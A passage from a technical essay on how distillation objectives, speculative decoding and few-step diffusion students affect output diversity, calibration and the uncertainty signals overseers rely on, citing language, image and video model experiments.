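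OLMo 2 shows the same effect on a larger scale. Its developers finetuned the models on example answers, again with forward KL, and the models' entropy fell on both the finetuning data and the original pretraining data. Zucchet and Linderman attribute the fall to the low entropy of the finetuning data. A developer who wants a student with varied outputs therefore has to check both the training objective and how varied the training answers are.

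### Why reverse KL usually lowers entropy

Reverse KL can be split into two parts:

reverse KL = −Σ q(x) ln p(x) − (student's entropy)

The first part is smallest when the student always picks the teacher's most likely token. The second part falls as the student's entropy rises. The two balance when the student matches the teacher exactly, but a student that can't do so may end up with more or less entropy than the teacher.

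Zucchet and Linderman built a toy language model with a vocabulary of 64 tokens. Each context is a fixed random list of 128 numbers, and the student is a single linear layer that turns those numbers into logits. The teacher has a different random distribution over the tokens for each context. The student uses the same layer for every context, so adding contexts makes the task harder.

With few contexts, the student matched the teacher, and its entropy was almost the same under every objective. As the number of contexts grew, forward KL raised the student's entropy above the teacher's, as the identity requires, and reverse KL lowered it below. With still more contexts, entropy under reverse KL also jumped above the teacher's. The same happened when the teacher spread its probability over many tokens.

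When the teacher is nearly uniform, every token is about equally likely, so the first term of reverse KL hardly depends on the student and the entropy term dominates. The student also can't reproduce the teacher's small preferences, because with 128 numbers per context and 2,048 contexts, the layer can capture only about a sixteenth of the gap between the teacher's entropy and the maximum possible. The student therefore comes out flatter than the teacher under both directions of KL.

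The reversal may matter little in practice. Zucchet and Linderman never saw reverse KL raise average entropy in real language models, although they expect it to do so in some contexts. Their toy results also suggest caution about mixing the two objectives. Early in training, entropy fell smoothly as they gave reverse KL more weight, but at convergence it fell abruptly, so a small change in the weight could have a large effect.

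To save computation, many developers compute the divergence between the two models using only the token the student sampled, which can also weaken the teacher's signal. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains that when the teacher assigns that token a low probability, the update lowers the token's logit and raises the others in proportion to the probabilities the student already gives them. The update therefore does little to directly raise the logit of an alternative that the teacher rates as more likely but the student almost never produces. Comparing the full distributions avoids this problem because the loss then includes that alternative even if the student did not sample it.

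### Separating the objective from on-policy sampling

On-policy distillation normally trains the student on its own answers, with a reverse KL loss at each token. Both choices follow from minimizing reverse KL over whole answers, so either might explain the students' low entropy.

To separate the effect of KL direction from the effect of whose answers are used for training, Zucchet and Linderman trained students with forward and reverse KL, each on the student's answers and on the teacher's. The student was always the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3-0.6B-Base, and the teachers were Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. All twelve runs used the same mathematics problems and compared the student's and teacher's full distributions at every token.

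Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it, for every teacher and whether the student trained on its own answers or the teacher's. Training on its own answers gave higher entropy, but this effect was only a third to a half as large as the effect of the KL direction. On-policy sampling therefore slightly offsets the narrowing from reverse KL.

Each combination had only one run, and numerical rounding froze some of the parameters that control the scale of the logits, so the experiment tests the direction of the effect and not the exact entropy identity. Because all the students are the same size, the experiment shows that the objective matters at a fixed speed, but it can't rule out that a smaller or faster student would lose more diversity.

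The setup came from *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026), in which Zhao, Xin and colleagues ran the same four combinations and averaged their training curves over three runs. They also found that the direction of the KL largely determined entropy, while the source of the answers had a much smaller effect. They compared training on the first 128 tokens of each answer with training on up to 4,096. The table shows results for on-policy students of the 4-billion-parameter teacher on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

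| Tokens trained on | Objective | Single-answer accuracy | Pass@3 | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | Forward KL | 34.3% | 55.6% | 3,876 |
| 128 | Reverse KL | 42.7% | 55.3% | 2,482 |
| 4,096 | Forward KL | 46.4% | 60.7% | 2,031 |
| 4,096 | Reverse KL | 47.4% | 60.0% | 8,189 |

Reverse KL gave better single answers but no gain in pass@3. In the longer runs, it also drove token entropy close to zero, and its pass@k, averaged over all four benchmarks and both teachers, was 1.4 points below forward KL's. This is weak evidence of lost coverage because k was only 3 or 5. The answers also ran almost to the 8,192-token limit, so some attempts may have failed because they ran out of tokens.

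Reverse KL doesn't have to end in collapse, though, because the training schedule matters too. Zhao and colleagues also tried starting with short answers and training on longer ones only while entropy stayed above a threshold. With the same teacher and still with reverse KL, pass@k averaged over the four benchmarks rose from 48.3% to 54.1%, and single-answer accuracy rose from 36.4% to 40.0%.

Collapse is a greater danger in self-distillation because the teacher's outputs narrow along with the student's. Besides the chemistry runs that collapsed under reverse KL, Zucchet and Linderman trained Qwen3-0.6B on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. At a learning rate of 0.00001, reverse KL left the model less accurate than before training, while objectives closer to forward KL still improved accuracy at 0.00003. After 500 steps, only pure forward KL had increased entropy.

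These results suggest that overseers should ask which objective a developer used, but the developer's answer may be unreliable. Zucchet and Linderman note that one self-distillation paper reports using reverse KL, but its code uses forward KL.

### Speculative decoding

A language model is slow partly because it must run once for every token. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (*Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, 2022) reduced the number of times a large model must run by having a small draft model propose several tokens. The large model then checks them in a single run, computing the probabilities for all the proposed positions in parallel.

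Let p(x) be the large model's probability for a token and q(x) the draft model's. The rule accepts a proposed token with probability

min(1, p(x) / q(x))

If the target model rejects a token, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement with probability proportional to max(0, p(x) − q(x)). Suppose the next word is the colour of a car, and the draft model never proposes pink.

| Word | Large model | Draft model | Accepted | Added after a rejection | Final output |
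|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Blue | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Pink | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The draft model proposes red too often, so the rule accepts red only 0.50/0.80, or 62.5%, of the time. It always accepts blue. Overall, it rejects 30% of proposals and replaces them with blue a third of the time and pink two thirds of the time. The final probabilities exactly match the large model's, even though the draft model never proposes pink.

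The same argument works for any two models. Accepted proposals contribute the smaller of p(x) and q(x) to each token's probability, and replacements contribute the rest of p(x). A poor draft model causes more rejections and slows generation, but it can't narrow the output. *DistillSpec* (2023) uses this to distil the large model into the draft model without reducing output diversity. Any modes the student drops only slow generation, which was still 10% to 45% faster than with an ordinary draft model.

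Leviathan and colleagues tested the method on an 11-billion-parameter model with a draft model of 77 million parameters. At temperature 1, the method made translation 2.6 times as fast and summarisation 2.3 times as fast. Google Research reports that it also speeds up AI Overviews, the generated summaries in Google Search.

The gain depends on having spare computing capacity, because the large model also processes tokens that the rule then rejects. The translation setting takes about three times the usual arithmetic, by Leviathan and colleagues' formula. Overseers who draw many samples at once may have little capacity to spare. Kozyrakis (2026), in *Cadence*, examined a single step of a server handling 112 requests. Standard speculative decoding raised total output by 13% but slowed 26% of the requests.

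Some faster versions also give up the guarantee. *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a widely used shortcut that draws the replacement from the large model's ordinary distribution. In the car example, that would cut pink from 20% to 6%. Leviathan and colleagues describe a more lenient rule that multiplies q(x) by a number below one before the comparison, and warn that it could reduce diversity. With a multiplier of 0.5, the rule would accept every red and blue draft, so pink would never appear.

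The damage may not show up on easy tests. *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* (2026) examined rules that accept any draft token whose probability under the large model meets a cutoff. Compared with sampling from the large model under the same cutoff, accuracy was 0.38 percentage points lower on GSM8K but 6.67 points lower on AIME, a much harder mathematics competition.

Exact speed-ups are also possible for diffusion models, though they are smaller than those from distillation. *Accelerated Diffusion Models via Speculative Sampling* (De Bortoli, Galashov and colleagues, 2025) drafts several denoising steps with little computation and checks them in parallel with the full model. This halved the number of network evaluations while drawing from exactly the same distribution, and gave similar speed-ups for robot controllers. *Accelerating Diffusion Sampling via Speculative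 Draft Trees* (Bullo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gained up to another 8.3% by drafting several alternative continuations at once. A few-step student can cut 40 steps to 4. Speculative methods show that some acceleration is possible without losing diversity, but they can't show that this holds for a tenfold acceleration. Testing that requires experiments on few-step students, such as training the same image model with different objectives or checking the spread of a one-step weather model.

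### What higher entropy doesn't guarantee

Most of the evidence against reverse KL is about entropy, which is different from coverage and calibration. A forward KL student has extra entropy because it fails to match the teacher. Zucchet and Linderman conclude that pretrained models tend to assign probability to continuations that don't belong in the data. A student can therefore have more entropy than its teacher and still miss some of the teacher's valid answers.

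The entropy identity provides a weak kind of calibration, since the student's average uncertainty matches its average loss on the training data. But suppose a student has an entropy of 1.2 nats in each of two contexts, with a loss of 0.4 in one and 2.0 in the other. Both averages are 1.2, yet an overseer can't tell from the student's uncertainty which context is harder. The identity also applies to tokens, whereas overseers usually want to know whether a whole answer is right.

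Developers still have a good reason to choose reverse KL. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, it improved single-answer accuracy by 2.45 percentage points on average. The risk from stray probability compounds over a long answer. If a student has a 0.1% chance at each step of producing a token that ruins the answer, it has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 tokens without one.

Lowering the sampling temperature can avoid some of that drawback without changing the objective, because it makes unlikely tokens rarer. When Zucchet and Linderman sampled at temperature 1, their forward KL students did worse on MATH500 than the untrained student. At 0.6, all twelve students did better than the untrained student, scoring 43.0% to 46.3% against 42.9%.

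Low entropy can also be a problem for developers who go on to train the student by reinforcement learning, which needs varied attempts to learn from. In one comparison by Zhao and colleagues, an on-policy reverse KL student started this stage at about 45% on MATH500 and fell to about 36%, while its forward KL counterpart rose from about 40% to 45%. In their long training runs, a mixture of the two objectives weighted towards forward KL kept most of the accuracy of pure reverse KL and prevented the collapse in entropy, but an even mixture still produced overlong answers.

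## The case that oversight can do without the lost diversity

A student can be less varied than its teacher without making oversight worse, if overseers did not need the variation it lost. The teacher may have had little diversity left to lose, or the student may lose mostly rephrasings and errors. Overseers who sample repeatedly only to gauge uncertainty may be able to estimate it from a single output instead.

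None of the research behind these arguments makes the whole case. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that diversity has limited practical value unless the outputs are good, but it is about preference training and uses such as brainstorming. Developers of single-pass uncertainty methods offer them as a substitute for repeated sampling that takes less computation, not as a remedy for narrow students. Applying either idea to the oversight of distilled models is an inference. The argument about teachers is also an inference, since the researchers who measured how narrow chatbots have become mostly regard this narrowness as a problem.

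### How narrow teachers already are

A chatbot starts as a base model, which developers train only to continue text. They then train it on example answers and on pairs of better and worse answers, and with reinforcement learning. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured diversity after each stage in Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. They drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

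| Model | Example answers | Preference pairs | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | | | −7 | 93% |

Karouzos and colleagues also estimated how many distinct answers the 16 samples contained. The average fell from about 3.4 for the base model to about 1.8 for the finished models, and to only 1.3 on GSM8K's school maths problems. The minimum is 1, so distilling such a model can't lower this number much further. The argument also applies beyond language models, since image generators usually run with strong guidance, which narrows their output, and some robot controllers settle on one way of acting before distillation.

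But the largest loss in the table came from distillation. Think's first stage trained it on about 2.3 million worked answers from two teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Karouzos and colleagues compared Think with its own base model and didn't measure the teachers, so the loss doesn't show that Think became narrower than they were. The teachers may have been equally narrow, in which case Think copied them faithfully. Instruct began as a copy of the distilled Think model, and training it on answers from a wider set of sources restored a median of 40% of the lost diversity. This suggests that the narrow choice of teachers caused part of the loss, although the two sets of training answers also differed in other ways.

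Preference training can narrow a model without any distillation. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the standard formula for the best possible result of training on a reward r with a penalty of strength λ for moving away from the base model π₀:

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp[r(y) / λ]

If the base model gives two answers equally often and their rewards differ by 0.1, training with λ = 0.1 makes the better-rewarded answer 2.7 times as likely as the other, and training with λ = 0.02 makes it 148 times as likely. A slight preference among raters can therefore nearly eliminate the other answer.

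How much this happens in practice varies a lot. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured the diversity in meaning of news summaries from Llama-3.1-8B. Diversity was 0.46 after training on example answers alone. After preference training, it was 0.35 with GRPO, 0.24 with DPO and 0.21 with PPO. Most of the models trained by pseudolabelling, in which a model supplies the training labels, scored 0.07 or 0.08. Pseudolabelling is close to distillation, so these scores suggest that even a preference-trained teacher may still have a lot of diversity that distillation could remove. Narrowing isn't universal either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models are more diverse than their target data, depending on the model and the dataset.

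A teacher that looks narrow may also have alternatives that it gives only on request. Dierking and colleagues trained three language models to favour one side of six cultural divides, such as individualism against collectivism. The models soon chose the trained side on nearly every new question. They could still argue the other side when told to, but this ability declined with further training, mostly because the models could no longer identify which answer belonged to which side. Training them only to identify the sides restored much of the ability. So a teacher's default answers understate what an overseer could get by asking, and a student trained only on those answers might lose the rest.

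Sixteen samples are even less informative about rare behaviour. An output that appears once in a thousand samples has a 1.6% chance of appearing among 16, so it hardly affects these measurements. Angell and colleagues showed, by repeatedly sampling safety-trained models, that a teacher that looks uniform can still have a great deal of diversity for distillation to remove or preserve. The argument about narrow teachers is reasonable for everyday answers but much weaker for monitoring.

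### Rephrasing and errors

Shypula and colleagues measure what they call effective semantic diversity, which counts only good outputs. They gave models 108 open-ended programming tasks and sampled 32 programs for each task. A program counted as good if it ran without errors on every test input, and two programs were treated as the same if they always produced the same results. A model that writes 8 working programs, all different, scores 8/32, or 0.25, while a model that writes 24 working programs of 12 kinds scores 12/32, or 0.375, even though its programs repeat more.

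Real models showed the same pattern. Preference-trained models had more effective diversity than base models or models trained only on example answers, because many more of their programs worked. Among the working programs alone, however, they produced more duplicates. The first result matters more to an overseer who wants one good program out of 32. An overseer looking for faults needs to see the programs that don't work, which the measure discards.

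Olmo 3 is evidence against the claim that models mostly lose rephrasing. On story prompts, the score for varied wording rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in Think, while diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) also gives evidence against the claim. In its regression, diversity of meaning rose nearly three times as steeply with token entropy in fine-tuned models as in base models. If that relationship is causal, reducing a tuned teacher's entropy removes more diversity of meaning than reducing a base model's entropy by the same amount.

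Errors explain more of the loss. When Karouzos and colleagues recalculated diversity using only correct answers, less than 10% of the drop remained on HumanEval, a coding test, so most of the diversity lost there was in mistakes. The share remaining was 38% on a second coding test, 57% to 64% on mathematics, and 83% on a test of following formatting instructions.

On GSM8K, an overseer loses nothing that matters. The base model gets 56% of the problems right with one sample, and a majority vote over 16 samples adds 24 points, bringing it to about 80%. Think gets 93% right with one sample. Voting adds only 0.4 points because Think's answers are nearly identical, but Think still scores well above the base model. Think hasn't lost coverage either, since every model in the comparison solves 94% to 97% of the problems at least once in 16 tries.

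The argument fails on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with common misconceptions. Voting over 16 answers made every model less accurate than answering once, because the models converged on the misconception. Think's answers were also 79% less diverse than the base model's. Karouzos and colleagues didn't separate true from false answers on this test, so it's unclear how many correct dissenting answers were lost, but an overseer who takes agreement as a sign of truth would be misled. On questions about contested values, where Think lost 78% of the diversity, there may be no error to remove.

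When wrong answers differ from one another, an overseer can use the disagreement as a sign of error. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how often wrong answers matched in two Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off, leaving the weights unchanged. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. On 500 mathematics problems, the probability of a match rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model and from 0.30 to 0.49 for the larger one.

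Reasoning modestly weakened the overseer's warning signal. A common score for such signals, AUROC, is the chance that a random wrong answer looks more doubtful than a random right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For the smaller model, disagreement between eight samples scored 0.95 on those mathematics problems without reasoning and 0.92 with it. On other tests the score fell from 0.87 to 0.81. Reasoning also made the models wrong less often, and the share of problems on which most samples were wrong shrank by a factor of 2.7. A distilled student that concentrates its errors without making fewer of them would have the weaker signal without the gain in accuracy.

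### Distilling an ensemble's disagreement

Overseers can gauge uncertainty by running several variants of a model, called an ensemble, and measuring how much their results differ. In *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation*, Nemani, Srijith and Kuśmierczyk (2025) trained students to estimate this disagreement in one pass. One of their teachers, BayesPE, ran the language model Mistral 7B on each text with several differently worded prompts. The other, a Bayesian teacher, ran the model many times with slightly different weights. Each run gave a probability for every possible label, such as "positive" or "negative" for a product review.

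An ordinary student learns only the average of these probabilities. If every run gives a review a 50% chance of being positive, the review is probably ambiguous. If the runs vary from 10% to 90%, the model doesn't know how to read it. The average is 50% both times. An evidential student can distinguish the two because it outputs a positive number α for each label instead of a probability. The numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible sets of probabilities:

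probability of label c = α_c / α₀, where α₀ is the sum of all the α's

Training adjusts the α's to make the teacher's individual runs as likely as possible. With α = (50, 50), the student gives "positive" a 50% chance and implies that nearly all runs would give it between 40% and 60%. With α = (2, 2), the student still gives 50% but implies that the runs are spread widely. The uncertainty due to disagreement between runs, called epistemic uncertainty, is the entropy of the runs' average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual runs. It is 0.005 nats for α = (50, 50) and 0.11 nats for α = (2, 2).

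Nemani and colleagues tested both kinds of student on four text-classification datasets. The students were the same size as the teacher and were faster only because they ran once per text. The table shows results with the BayesPE teacher. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, so lower is better.

| Dataset | Speed-up | Teacher's calibration error | Evidential student | Ordinary student |
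|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 17× | 0.021 | 0.011 | 0.013 |
| SST2 (sentiment) | 14× | 0.029 | 0.017 | 0.025 |
| YouTube comments | 11× | 0.031 | 0.097 | 0.015 |
| Yahoo questions | 36× | 0.194 | 0.042 | 0.123 |

Accuracy never fell more than half a point below the teacher's and sometimes exceeded it. A perfect copy couldn't beat its teacher, so Nemani and colleagues attribute the gains to side effects of training, such as using the correct labels to decide when to stop. On YouTube comments, the evidential student's calibration was three times worse than the teacher's, and the ordinary student did much better. With the Bayesian teacher, which was better calibrated, the evidential student's calibration error was between 0.010 and 0.021 on all four datasets.

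Such a student's uncertainty can help identify text unlike its training data. When Nemani and colleagues trained the student only on Amazon reviews, its total uncertainty picked out YouTube comments with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.86 for the teacher. For SST2, the student scored 0.82 and the teacher 0.40. These results are encouraging, but they don't show whether the student is least certain where it is wrong. The student also understated how much the runs disagreed, since its average epistemic uncertainty on the YouTube comments was 0.03, compared with the teacher's 0.08.

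The Dirichlet output loses some of the teacher's range too. Every α in this method is greater than 1, so the distribution can have only one peak. If half the runs give 5% and half give 95%, the best fit is a flat distribution, which shows that the runs vary but not that they cluster around two values.

The method also needs a fixed list of labels, so it can't handle free text. In *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*, Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to use a language model's internal state to predict how the model's possible answers would be spread in meaning. Its AUROC for predicting wrong answers to trivia questions was 0.71, compared with 0.80 for semantic entropy computed from actual samples. Training used 32 sampled answers to each of 4,000 prompts. Like evidential distillation, the network needs varied outputs only during training. If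 the sampled model's answers have already become less varied, the network learns to predict that narrower range.

### Reading uncertainty from one answer

The Calibrated Entropy Score needs no ensemble and no trained student. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, compute it from the entropy of the model's distribution at each token of a single answer:

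score = √[F(average entropy) × F(highest entropy)]

F(h) is the share of tokens in a set of reference answers with an entropy of h or less. If F is 0.60 at an answer's average token entropy and 0.95 at its highest, the score is √(0.60 × 0.95), or about 0.75. A higher score makes an answer more suspicious. The score includes the highest entropy because entropy may be high only at the word that matters, such as a name or a date, and an average over the whole answer would hide that.

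Ideally, a person or another model has judged the reference answers correct, but using all answers unchecked worked about as well. Villani and colleagues tested ten language models on eight question-answering datasets. The unchecked version beat semantic entropy in 72% of comparisons and was statistically level with the best methods that draw several samples. Its absolute performance was modest. For GPT-4o-mini, its AUROC ranged from 0.62 to 0.74 across the datasets, and averaging the token entropies did nearly as well. The same answers served as reference and test, which may have slightly inflated the results.

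Distillation could interfere with this score because some training objectives push token entropy towards zero. If a student's entropies are all half the teacher's, recomputing F from the student's own answers solves the problem, since every answer keeps its place in the ranking. Using the teacher's reference answers would make the student's mistakes look safe, because their entropies would be low compared with the teacher's. If distillation removes entropy mainly where the student is wrong, no recalibration can restore the score's ability to flag those mistakes.

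Althoubi's results also suggest caution about applying such signals to new material. Within a single model, the AUROC of answer-token entropy ranged from 0.39 to 0.80 depending on the test, while entropy computed over eight sampled answers averaged between 0.83 and 0.88 for every model. This was not a test of the Calibrated Entropy Score, which covers every token in an answer. But when Althoubi fitted a combination of signals to one model family and applied it to another, its calibration error was 3.5 times that of a combination fitted to the second family. Overseers should therefore recalibrate for each student instead of reusing the teacher's thresholds.

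Confident mistakes are harder to detect with both single-pass and multi-sample methods. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied questions on which a model gave the same wrong answer 15 times out of 15. For Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.88 on errors that varied to 0.46 on these repeated errors. A score based on token probabilities fell less, from 0.82 to 0.63. A probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal states, scored 0.79 on the repeated errors, but 0.73 when its training questions came from a different dataset. If a student repeats its errors more than its teacher did, single-pass signals may therefore detect them better than sampling does, though not well.

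A single-pass uncertainty score can flag a response but can't provide another answer, so the overseer still has to reject the response, ask a person or get an alternative elsewhere. In best-of-n, drawing more samples for the same compute might partly make up for a student's narrow outputs, but a better uncertainty score doesn't, and it doesn't show what else the model might do. A second model can sometimes help. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B kept repeating a wrong answer on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B did. The student's own teacher may be less useful for this, because the student has also learned to imitate the teacher's mistakes.

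## Image and video models: objective or number of steps?

Research on image models has come closest to separating the effect of the training objective from that of the number of steps. Among students that all take four steps, coverage depends heavily on the training objective, and at least one objective preserved it. Researchers still haven't varied the number of steps while keeping the objective fixed.

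### Five released students

Wang and colleagues compared five publicly available few-step students with their multi-step teachers: SD3.5-Large-Turbo, Qwen-Image-Lightning, Z-Image-Turbo, Sana-Sprint and LCM-SDXL. They generated 256 images per prompt with each model and graded them automatically on four benchmarks. GenEval, for example, checks whether the requested objects appear with the right attributes and in the right places. GenEval2 splits each prompt into separate requirements and scores each one.

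With one picture per prompt, every student beat its teacher on every benchmark. As the number of pictures grew, the teacher overtook the student in 16 of the 20 comparisons, and the four exceptions all involved the student LCM-SDXL. The teachers often took the lead early. On GenAI-Bench, with a pass mark of 0.8, the teachers of the other four students were ahead by the eighth picture.

The size of the loss varied a lot. On GenEval2, Z-Image-Turbo produced no acceptable picture in 256 tries for 16.8% of prompts, compared with 1.1% for its teacher. On GenEval, Qwen-Image led its student by only 1.4 percentage points with 256 pictures per prompt.

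Some of the variety the students lost could have been errors, which an overseer would not need. To check this, Wang and colleagues generated 100 pictures each with the teacher, SD3.5-Large, and its Turbo student, using three prompts that both models always got right. They compared the pictures using CLIP, a network that turns pictures into lists of numbers so that similar content gets similar numbers. The average distance between two pictures was 2.5 to 3.4 times larger for the teacher. So the student had also lost variety among correct pictures, at least on these three prompts.

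Grading mistakes matter more with 256 pictures than with one, because the grader has more chances to pass a bad picture. Wang and colleagues estimated the error rate by grading pictures against the wrong prompts. GenEval2's grader passed 1 of 3,200 such pictures, and GenAI-Bench's passed none of 2,108. At GenEval2's rate, a grader has a 7.7% chance of passing at least one of 256 bad pictures. Such mistakes could add at most 0.1 points to Z-Image's coverage on GenEval2, where it led the student by 15.6 points.

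A grader is more likely to wrongly pass a near miss than a picture of something else, so they also recounted with two successes required per prompt instead of one. The four teachers still overtook their students, after at most twice as many pictures. The pass mark mattered more: with a mark of 0.9, SD3.5-Large and Sana overtook their students only towards the end of the 256 pictures. Someone who needs a nearly perfect picture would therefore take much longer to notice what those two students had lost.

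LCM-SDXL, the exception, is a consistency student. It stayed ahead of SDXL on the overall score of all four benchmarks, although SDXL matched it at 256 pictures when Wang and colleagues scored GenAI-Bench pictures only as pass or fail. Sana-Sprint was also trained with consistency distillation, but with an added adversarial loss, in which a second network learns to recognise the student's pictures and the student learns to fool it. Sana overtook Sana-Sprint on every benchmark. The adversarial loss may be responsible, but these five pairs also differ in architecture, training data and teacher, so comparing them can't show whether it is.

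### One teacher and three objectives

Wang and colleagues therefore distilled one teacher, FLUX.1-dev, into several students with the same architecture, the same million training pictures and the same four steps. The teacher takes 50. Only the objective differed:

- DMD2 combines distribution matching with an adversarial loss. The developers of Qwen-Image and Z-Image have adopted this recipe.
- ADD uses an adversarial loss without distribution matching.
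- MeanFlow trains the student to predict the teacher's average velocity over a stretch of its path, so that one long step can replace many short ones. Wang and colleagues group it with consistency distillation.

They tested each student repeatedly during training, with 128 pictures per GenEval2 prompt. DMD2's best-of-64 score rose at first and then fell, while its pictures for a given prompt became more alike. MeanFlow's score rose throughout, and the variety of its pictures hardly changed. ADD's score peaked early, and its pictures were always less varied than the teacher's. The table compares the students at the end of training with the teacher, using the best score among k pictures.

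| Objective | Guidance scale | Student compared with teacher |
|---|---|---|
| DMD2 | 1 | Ahead, but by less as k grows |
| DMD2 | 3.5 | Ahead at small k, behind at large k |
| DMD2 | 7 | Behind from k = 8, by over 11 points at k = 64 |
| ADD | 3.5 | Ahead up to k = 16, behind at 32 and 64 |
| MeanFlow | 3.5 | Ahead at every k |

All of these students take four steps, so the number of steps can't explain why they differ. MeanFlow's result also means that going from 50 steps to four doesn't have to reduce coverage.

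Guidance matters too, as the three DMD2 rows show. When Wang and colleagues raised the guidance of ordinary multi-step models from 1 to 7, more prompts succeeded nearly every time, but in five of six tests more prompts also failed every time. ADD and the more strongly guided DMD2 students differed from their teacher in the same way. Guidance doesn't explain all of the loss, because even at a scale of 1 the DMD2 student lost variety and coverage late in training. A developer who keeps DMD2 could still limit the loss by using weaker guidance or stopping training earlier.

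The experiment used only one teacher. No student used distribution matching alone, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of reverse KL from that of the adversarial loss, and ADD's results suggest that an adversarial loss can narrow outputs by itself. MeanFlow also scored better than its teacher, so something other than preserved coverage, perhaps the training pictures, must explain the improvement. Its steady CLIP distances are better evidence that it kept the teacher's variety.

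*SDMD* (Kim, Li and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion with more teachers. It adds an optimal transport term to distribution matching. Optimal transport measures the least movement needed to turn one set of pictures into another. Every teacher picture has to be paired with some student picture, so the term penalizes a student for missing a mode. With two to four steps, the SDMD students of FLUX.1-dev, Qwen-Image-20B and the video model Wan2.1-14B were more diverse than DMD2 students.

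### Video students

Wang and colleagues found a similar division in video models that generate a clip piece by piece. They sampled 64 videos per prompt, using 20 prompts for each of 16 aspects of VBench, a video benchmark. Self-Forcing and Causal-Forcing, two students trained by distribution matching, beat their teacher, Wan, with one video per prompt but soon fell behind as the number of videos grew.

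Causal-CD, a consistency student, had lower visual quality than Wan however many videos were sampled, but its scores for matching the prompt tended to catch up with Wan's as more were sampled. This result is less attractive than MeanFlow's, because a user who wants one good-looking video would prefer the distribution-matching students. The lower visual quality may not come from distillation, because AR-Diffusion, a multi-step model that also generates videos piece by piece, showed the same pattern.

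### What happens in the first step

In *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models*, Gandikota and Bau (2025) tested whether distillation erases a student's knowledge of some kinds of picture. If it did, a change in sampling couldn't bring them back. They used Concept Sliders, small sets of weight changes that each control one attribute, such as a person's age. They trained the sliders on SDXL and added them to four of its students without further training. The age slider raised the match between picture and description by 20.4% in SDXL and by 17.8% to 27.1% in the students.

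Gandikota and Bau also identified the main ways in which SDXL's pictures of a car vary, and the sliders for these variations worked on the students too. They conclude that the students still represent this variation but rarely produce it from random noise. That may be slightly too strong, since a slider trained on SDXL carries some information from SDXL into the student. Still, the result suggests that a student can produce more varied images than its ordinary samples show.

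To find out when variety disappears, they looked at the finished picture each model predicts at every step. After a student's first step, the prediction already had most of the final composition. SDXL needed about 30% of its steps to get that far.

Fixing the composition early doesn't necessarily reduce diversity if different noise still leads to different compositions. LCM-SDXL, one of the students that fixed the composition in the first step, kept its coverage in Wang and colleagues' tests.

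Gandikota and Bau then used SDXL for the first of the four steps and a DMD2 student for the other three. They generated 100 images for each of five prompts and measured the average distance between images with DreamSim, a model that predicts how similar people find two images. The distance was 0.337 for SDXL, 0.264 for the student and 0.350 for the combination. Using the student for the first step and SDXL for the later ones did not improve diversity.

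*A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation* reports a similar experiment on a four-step student of SD3-Medium. Replacing the student's first step with the teacher's seven corresponding steps raised diversity, measured with the image network DINOv3, from 0.214 to 0.312. This increase was 91% of the gain from replacing more of the student's steps. The first step covers about a tenth of the way from noise to picture, so most of the loss happens while the picture is still almost pure noise.

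Gandikota and Bau blame the loss on compressing many steps into a few, but their own experiment points to the weights, which distillation changes. They had SDXL take the first step and the student take the rest. This combination also takes four steps, and it worked best when SDXL's step was exactly as long as the student's own first step. If the length of that step were the problem, SDXL should have had it too.

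SDXL can take such a long step safely because its first prediction is only a blurred average, and a step towards it leaves most of the composition open. Distribution matching scores the finished picture, so training can improve that picture by making the first step move towards a safe composition regardless of the noise.

### Three ways to repair the first step

Using the teacher for the first step requires no training. In Gandikota and Bau's tests it took 0.64 seconds per picture, the same as the student alone, while SDXL took 9.22 seconds. FID, for which lower is better, improved from 15.5 to 10.8. The main drawback is that both models have to be loaded into memory. Skipping the student's first step avoids loading the teacher, takes 0.53 seconds and also increases diversity, but the pictures score lower for quality and for matching the prompt. Some of the benefit may come from weaker guidance,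 since the combination was most diverse when SDXL used almost no guidance.

A developer can instead change the distillation itself. In DP-DMD, a method from Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity-Preserved Distribution Matching Distillation for Fast Visual Synthesis*, the teacher takes its first five steps from some starting noise, and the student learns to reach the same point in one. The target for the student's first step is

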